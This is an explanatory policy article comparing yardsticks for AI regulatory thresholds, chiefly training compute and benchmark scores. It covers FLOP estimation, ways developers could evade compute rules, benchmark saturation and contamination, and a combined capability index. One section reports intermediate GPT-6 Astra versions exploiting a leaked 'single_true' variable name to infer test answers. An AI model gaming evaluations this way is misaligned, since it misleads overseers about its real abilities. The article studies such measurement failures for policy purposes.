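# Compute, Benchmarks, Task Length, Autonomy and Economic Share as Triggers for AI Policy

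## What a capability threshold is and what it sets off

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a rule that imposes a duty once a measured quantity passes a set value. The duty usually falls on the company developing the AI system, and occasionally on a government. Thresholds matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models can write software, analyse scientific data and carry out long tasks on a computer, but the same abilities could help an attacker break into a network or design a pathogen. Legislators and AI companies therefore want closer scrutiny of the strongest systems without burdening the many weaker ones.

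The quantity a rule measures is its yardstick. Five yardsticks dominate the debate: the amount of computation used to train a model, its scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the length of task it can complete, its autonomy (how far it can work without human help), and the share of paid work that AI can do or does. Rules based on different yardsticks cover different systems at different times, so the choice of yardstick determines who has which duties, and when.

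Industry documents often use the term more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses it in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) for a limit on one specific dangerous ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. The brief treats compute thresholds as a separate type. The wider sense makes the yardsticks easier to compare.

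### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value on some measure under more scrutiny. Thresholds are much older than AI. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and American banking law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision.

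Any such rule has four parts: the quantity, the cut-off, who measures it and when, and the duty that follows. One example is a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 as a safeguard against job losses from AI. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. The quantity is the unemployment rate, and the cut-off is 8.5%. Government statisticians measure the rate every month, and the duty is to keep paying benefits for longer.

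The European Union's AI Act has the same parts, but the developer does the measuring. The Act sets its threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its main cut-off is 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant training run.

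Letting companies measure themselves can make a rule ineffective. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let each company decide whether it was covered. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies did nothing visible to comply, and the policy did not have the effect its drafters wanted.

Sometimes a threshold has a defined cut-off but no stated way to measure it. One level in the safety framework of the AI company Anthropic depended on a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where the rate is roughly the pace at which its models gain in power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic put a fairly precise number on the acceleration but did not indicate how it would measure it. Nobody outside the company could tell when a model had crossed such a threshold.

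Some duties are much heavier than others. Reporting is among the lightest. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the next administration revoked, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Outside testing and security cost more. Under the version of Anthropic's framework just mentioned, the company had to move to a stricter standard of safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold.

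The heaviest duty a threshold can set off is to stop training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international pause on training above a compute limit. It argues that capability tests cannot be the main trigger for the pause because testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of. Regulators would instead use the tests to adjust the compute limit as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

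### The risk and the proxy

Legislators want to limit harm, but nobody can measure harm before it happens. They could instead limit risk directly, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, supported by decades of accident data. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk limits the most direct link to what matters to society, but difficult to apply to frontier AI, which lacks such a historical record and may fail in new ways.

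Rule-makers therefore fall back on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk. Bommasani and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this approach. First, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides systems at a single point, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP escapes duties that apply to a nearly identical model trained with slightly more. Second, a rule based on numbers tends to focus on what can be quantified, even when much of the underlying risk cannot be.

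Some measures track risk more directly than others. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. A developer with a better algorithm can build a dangerous model with less compute. A capable model may add little risk if the people who would misuse it face other obstacles. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that company thresholds often neglect such outside factors, including the threat landscape. Measuring capability directly avoids the first problem, but capability is still only a proxy for risk.

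A proxy can produce false positives, which are harmless systems that the threshold flags, and false negatives, which are dangerous systems that it misses. Suppose that developers have released 100 models, of which 10 could cause severe harm, and that a compute cut-off flags 20 models, 8 of them dangerous. The rule then produces 12 false positives and 2 false negatives. Lowering the cut-off until it flags 40 models, 9 of them dangerous, reduces false negatives from 2 to 1 but raises false positives from 12 to 31.

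The lower cut-off catches one more dangerous model but also burdens 19 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the duty it triggers. Filing 19 needless short reports is a small burden, but a required pause would needlessly halt 19 projects. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a compute threshold set below the frontier, which is the most cautious choice but may create unnecessary regulatory burdens.

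Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a better proxy or a second test. Suppose evaluators test all 40 models above the lower line and clear 25 of the 31 harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones. Fifteen models now carry the full duty, with 6 false positives and 1 false negative. Both figures are lower than under the original rule, but this takes 40 evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators, if they use compute at all, use it in this way, as a cheap first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

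A filter of this kind misses any dangerous model that falls below its first threshold. Specialist systems are the obvious candidates, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Unlike in the example, a real regulator does not know which ten models are dangerous and can only estimate how often the rule errs. That is partly why researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers defend them, others reject them as poor proxies, and others accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk.

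### Five yardsticks compared

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible AI thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the properties of the finished model, or its impact once people use it. Each type has precedents outside AI. US rules limit the lead content of children's products, a property of the product, to 100 parts per million. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a measure of impact, placing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Compute falls under the cost of building the model. Benchmark scores, task length and autonomy are properties of the model or the system built around it, and economic share, in its most common form, measures impact.

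| Yardstick | Unit | When the value is known | Who holds the data | Who can influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Before training, as an estimate; after training, as a total | The developer; in part, the data-centre operator | The developer, through what it counts and how it divides up training |
| Benchmark scores | Percentage of questions or tasks solved, or an index built from several tests | After training | The developer; outside testers with access | The developer, through training data and test settings; the test's designers |
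| Task time horizon | Minutes or hours that a human expert needs for the task | After training | The developer; outside evaluators | Evaluators, through the choice of tasks; the developer, through tools and computing budget |
| Autonomy | No agreed unit; usually levels or written descriptions | After training, and more fully after release | The developer; outside evaluators; users | The developer, through the tools and permissions it gives the system |
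| Economic share | Percentage of tasks, jobs or paid work | After training, for work AI could do; after adoption, for work it does | AI companies, employers and statistical agencies | Employers, through adoption; AI companies, through prices and the data they release |

The timing column shows when each measure becomes available, which limits the duties it can trigger. A developer plans its compute before training starts, so a compute rule can require safeguards during training. A benchmark score is available only once the model exists, which is too late for those safeguards but in time to set conditions on release. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about training data, arguing that a legislator can hardly expect a company to govern its data in a particular way if the company learns only after deployment that the rule covers it.

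A measure that is available early can be harder to check than one that comes later. An outside tester with access to the model can rerun an evaluation, whereas confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Economic data are scattered among many holders. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its *Economic Policy Framework* that government statistics do not yet track AI adoption quickly enough or in enough detail, and that usage data from a single company cannot fill the gap.

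Company size is missing from the table because Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it in its ordinary form. A small firm can build a highly influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a headcount rule would also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Financial tests are still used alongside other measures. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Requiring both conditions excludes a car maker with a chatbot project, but also a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed for such models falls.

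### Matching the trigger to the purpose

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to drop the assumption, common in arguments over yardsticks, that policy needs a single best one. The report, written for the research organisation RAND, with prose largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built the system. Then products and workplaces take it up, and only later do productivity, employment or national security change on a large scale. The gaps between stages vary widely. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

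Different harms begin at different stages. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem from the day it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Sarma and colleagues conclude that security rules should follow demonstrated capability, and that evaluators therefore need access before release. They add that building the means to evaluate models earlier than needed wastes some money, but meeting a dangerous capability unprepared could do far more damage. Job losses come with adoption and show up in employment, wages and productivity, so economic policy can respond to observed effects. They also argue that support for research and infrastructure needs no trigger, because stopping and starting such programmes is expensive.

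Anthropic's two frameworks, both from June 2026, follow this division. The safety proposal uses compute and money as triggers for duties of testing, disclosure and security, and possibly for a block on deployment. The economic proposal uses the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare, for example with wage insurance and investment accounts for citizens. At about 10%, they would extend unemployment benefits and expand retraining, and above historical peaks they would move to lasting income support and new taxes. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, includes a similar proposal for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeds defined thresholds.

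The two kinds of trigger can give opposite results at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had found that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Unemployment was well below Wyden's 8.5% trigger, although developers had long since passed the EU's compute line. A trigger based on unemployment would therefore not have flagged any dangerous models.

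The unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger even for income support. It cannot separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession, though this hardly matters for income support, since a worker without a job needs money either way. Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic notes that the triggers of the existing American programme for extending benefits can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. The rate can also stay low while pay and job security get worse, so Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income as well. Sarma and colleagues admit that sudden, widespread automation could happen too quickly for a policy that waits for evidence. They propose building the payment systems and training capacity years ahead, and using observed effects only to decide when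 to switch them on.

These purposes also overlap. Anthropic says it would support regulation to manage the pace of displacement at the 10% level if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. An economic trigger would then restrain the use of AI, as a safety rule might.

Sarma and colleagues also distrust any automatic "trip wires". They note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They suggest concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but these would prompt governments to rethink their assumptions without binding anyone. Such triggers work better for planning than for law, because a company has to know whether a legal duty applies to it, so someone must eventually choose a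 quantity and set a number. The practical questions about each candidate quantity are which systems it flags, how early, how reliably, and how a developer or anyone else with a stake in the result could game it.

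## Training compute as the yardstick

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's revoked order both apply to training compute. Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute with one line of arithmetic.

### Estimating the figure

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the training software then works out how to change every parameter to reduce the error (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the standard approximation:

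training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, more than three times the European cut-off. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning they divide their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only the active parameters because the model doesn't use the others for that token. A sparse model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. If the model had 670 billion parameters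 in total, using that number by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

The other common method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large training runs. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate within 30%.

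Outsiders often have neither set of facts, in which case Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between the two in models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It treats its "speculative" entries as accurate only within a factor of about 30, so a speculative entry of 3 × 10^25 could be 10^24. Estimates made from benchmark scores also cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts those scores, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of studies of that relation.

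### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of the yardstick. One of its main points is that developers know a model's training compute in advance, so a regulator can require protection against theft while the model is still in training. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and it does not go out of date as a benchmark does once models score near its maximum.

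They also argue that outsiders can check training compute. A data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design or data. So far, however, governments rely on the figures that developers report.

They argue that a developer that evades a compute threshold by using less compute with the same algorithm gets a weaker model. A developer can, however, deliberately fail a benchmark without making its model less capable. Compute also tracks spending, which keeps universities and start-ups out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures are optimistic and leave out staff and experiments. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training at the 10^25 scale at tens of millions of dollars.

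The weakest part of the case is the link between compute and risk, which depends on three correlations. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Researchers have measured the first relation closely, in formulas called scaling laws. The relation between error and ability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk depends on circumstances outside the model as well as on its ability.

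Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. They think a developer whose model exceeds the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, which it may drop if the tests find little danger. The lasting safeguards should depend on the test results rather than on the compute figure.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, defends compute thresholds on the grounds that, without a filter, every new model would need an expensive evaluation for dangerous abilities, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. This is a good argument for having some filter. Whether compute is the right one depends on how many models would be flagged for testing and how many dangerous ones would be missed.

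### How many models a fixed line catches

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of such models, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI names another 22 that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year.

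Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of frontier AI models. They began with the total compute the world will devote to AI. Historical data suggested that it would grow by a factor of 6.3 a year, and a more detailed analysis suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a central rate of about 4.1. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

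Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and nearly all the rest went to models within a factor of 100. They assumed this pattern would continue and ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities at random. The table shows the cumulative number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

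| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

As a check, they ran the model on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which weakens the check. The medians are probably too low, because the forecast draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many lesser-known ones.

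Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are only partly independent, since both extrapolate from the same database.

The number of models a European regulator would have to oversee could differ from both forecasts. Some of these models will never be on sale in Europe, which lowers the number. But DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so Epoch AI, which counts training runs rather than products, counts the two as one model. A law that treated such variants separately would cover more models.

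### A line that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator might record the largest run at the start of each quarter and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run would reduce the median to 6 to 8. Unlike the number of models above a fixed threshold, these numbers hardly change from year to year, so an agency could plan its staffing around them.

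The drawback of a moving threshold is that a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-tenth threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a new model like the 400-billion-parameter one above would fall below it. After another year of fivefold growth, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. A moving threshold suits a regulator looking for unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but a fixed one makes more sense for a known danger that appears at a known scale. A moving threshold also leaves developers unsure whether they are covered if a rival keeps its largest run secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold.

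A legislator can also choose a fixed threshold and revise it later, but Heim and Koessler point out that it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then take less compute to reach. Evidence that the models in scope are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the falling price of chips, which brings ever smaller companies into scope. There is also little consensus on the level among proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four of them name a limit above which training would be banned, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

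### What weakens the proxy

Better algorithms are part of ordinary progress, and developers would pursue them even if no law mentioned compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improved methods are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 6 × 10^23 in three years. Developers can't produce these savings on demand to avoid a legal duty, but a company that already has a better algorithm can choose whether to build a stronger model or stop just below the threshold. Regularly revising the threshold accounts for the general trend, but not for a company that is well ahead of it.

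Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly do this because small models are cheaper to run, but it could also be used to evade compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times, and they recommend that regulators allow for this when they calculate a distilled model's compute. Their evidence is uneven. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, but some of the larger savings come from comparing a distilled model with the stronger model it learned from, which may still be better.

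Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text needs only forward passes, so this takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, although the student draws on a teacher that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A regulator who has already tested the teacher has a good idea of what the student might do. The danger is greater when the regulator has never seen the teacher because a company kept it in-house.

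Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces successful attempts, usually comes after pre-training, the main training run. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore compute spent after pre-training, because scaling laws described only pre-training, later training typically added about 1% to the total, and developers everywhere would have had to recalculate after each adjustment. They knew that improvements after pre-training could have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but proposed setting a lower threshold to allow for this. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations.

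That advice is now out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Some of the gain comes from the extra computation these models use when answering, so the index cannot show how much is due to training. But a rule that counts only pre-training now leaves out an important source of ability.

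Such a rule is also easy to evade. A developer could stop pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train on general-purpose data for another 5 × 10^24 and call the second stage fine-tuning. To catch disguised training without covering every small adjustment, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement distinguishable from random variation is about 2%, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The second stage in the example adds 56%, so it would count. The 15% threshold works less well for methods that do not follow the scaling law, and the paper mentions a fine-tuning technique that greatly improved performance with 1% of the original compute or less.

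**Inference compute**, the computation a model uses to answer a query or carry out a task, can substitute for training compute. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce hundreds of answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is efficient usually matches one trained with about 100 times more compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the same ratio: an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. The paper compares existing compute rules and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

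Most of this is ordinary progress too, since longer reasoning makes for better products. Using it to evade a law is expensive, because the developer saves on training once but pays extra for every answer. A company with millions of users would quickly lose money, but the cost could be acceptable to someone with a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in one program. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to include inference in the total, but a developer cannot know during training how much computing power its customers will use. Evaluators can address the problem more easily by testing the model with a generous computing budget, although that helps only with models that are tested.

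### Whether the largest runs still come first

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if models trained with less catch up later, and that a threshold only has to identify those first models. Transformer wrote in 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the largest training runs.

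The claim is plausible, but outsiders can no longer check it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the capability index in September 2026, with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, an older model. The newer models may well have used more compute, so this does not refute the claim, but Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no high-precision estimates for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A regulator with the power to demand the figures could settle the question.

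Even if the largest models do reach dangerous abilities first, their lead may be short. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with freely downloadable parameters, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities. Such a model may still be large, so the lag measures how fast abilities spread, not how far the compute requirement falls. A compute threshold that catches the first model with a dangerous ability gives governments a warning, but it does not stop others from reaching the same ability below the threshold soon afterwards.

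The reply is weakest for specialist systems. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that their abilities depend much more on the quality of their data. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense, because researchers had not established scaling laws for such tools and a threshold that low could cover many developers.

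### Which computation counts

There is no standard method for adding up training compute. Researchers usually count only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Does it count for the European Commission? |
|---|---|
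| Fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
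| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

The rule on synthetic data can decide whether a distilled model is covered. In the earlier example, generating a trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer generates 15 trillion and keeps only the best trillion, generation alone takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student exceeds the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its synthetic data before training on it, though its rivals could then use the data too.

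The objection to counting fine-tuning is that there are far too many modified models for a regulator to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website at the end of 2024. The European Commission avoids most of this burden through a rule in its *General FAQ*, under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

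The two ways of counting differ most when models are merged. A developer that averages the parameters of two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, does almost no new training, so the researchers' convention would give a figure close to zero. The Commission would add the two to get 1.2 × 10^25. Adding them closes a loophole but may overstate the merged model's capability, which need not match that of a model trained with the full amount in a single run.

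On the Commission's logic, compute from an abandoned training run counts if the developer restarts from its saved parameters, but not if the developer starts again from scratch and keeps only the lessons learned. Only the company's own records would show which happened. The permitted margin of error adds to the uncertainty near the threshold, because a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

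## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

A threshold based on benchmark scores measures what the finished model can do, so it avoids the dispute over which computation to count. Software usually grades the answers, and the rule could be short. For example, certain duties could apply to any model that solves more than 60% of the tasks on a named test.

OpenAI uses cut-offs of this kind in its own safety testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report released with the model, gives several "indicative thresholds". In one test the model designed DNA sequences, and the threshold was to beat a freely available design program 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 11% of the time. OpenAI based the 90% partly on a survey of 20 independent experts. Every test needs a judgement like this, because a percentage has no fixed relation to harm.

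### Why a single test wears out

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. When researchers published it in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Models cannot legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

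An 85% cut-off on MMLU would have flagged GPT-4 and then every frontier model since 2024. Saturation does not invalidate those results, since a model that has passed the cut-off still has the ability. But the test can no longer support a higher cut-off. Some answers in MMLU's key are wrong, so a 95% cut-off would flag only models that had memorised those errors. A regulator also cannot use the scores to tell how far a model is above the 85% cut-off.

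Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A law can easily take that long to pass. In late 2025, the hardest benchmarks still seemed well beyond the best models. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has also retired two tests it used to identify an earlier level of dangerous cyber ability, because its models had saturated both.

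### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, was for a time a standard test of programming ability. The model is given a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

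OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For one problem, they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. These faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole set, so a model seeing the problems for the first time might struggle to score much above 84%.

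OpenAI also found contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test's questions or answers. It had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the description omitted.

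Contamination and faulty grading make each other worse. A model that solves a problem afresh may fail a badly written test that a model with the answer memorized would pass. The 31 problems account for 6 percentage points of the score, so with a cut-off at 80%, memorization could have decided whether a duty applied.

### Two cases from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated one of GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores, on ExploitBench. The benchmark contains 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the given flaw and used a different one that it recalled from memory.

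OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Its 100% score on the earlier version was a doubtful measurement, but a rule that flagged Astra because of that score would have been right to do so.

Part of an answer can also leak through the test's own software. In another test, the model received five protein designs and had to identify any that would attach to a given target. Exactly one did each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true". If a correct answer means naming exactly the right set of designs, a random guess has one chance in 31 without this hint and one in five with it. The final model scored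 0%, against a threshold of 30%, so the leak caused no false alarm. OpenAI found the leak only by reading transcripts and has retired the test.

It has also retired the DNA test. The grader compared designs using another program's predictions, not laboratory results, so a model could have raised its score just by learning that program's mistakes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

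A combined index depends less on the faults of any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has an ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with this formula:

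expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on a test with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on a test with a slope of 0.21. A steeper test is better at separating models of similar ability, but only within a narrow range of ability.

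The index can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not taken | 140 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 160 |

Model B took both tests, so its scores can be used to compare their difficulty. Its 88% on the easy test implies an ability of 150, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) = 0.88. Since it scored 50% on the hard test, that test must also have a difficulty of 150. Model C's 73% then puts its ability 10 points above the hard test's difficulty and 20 points above model A's ability.

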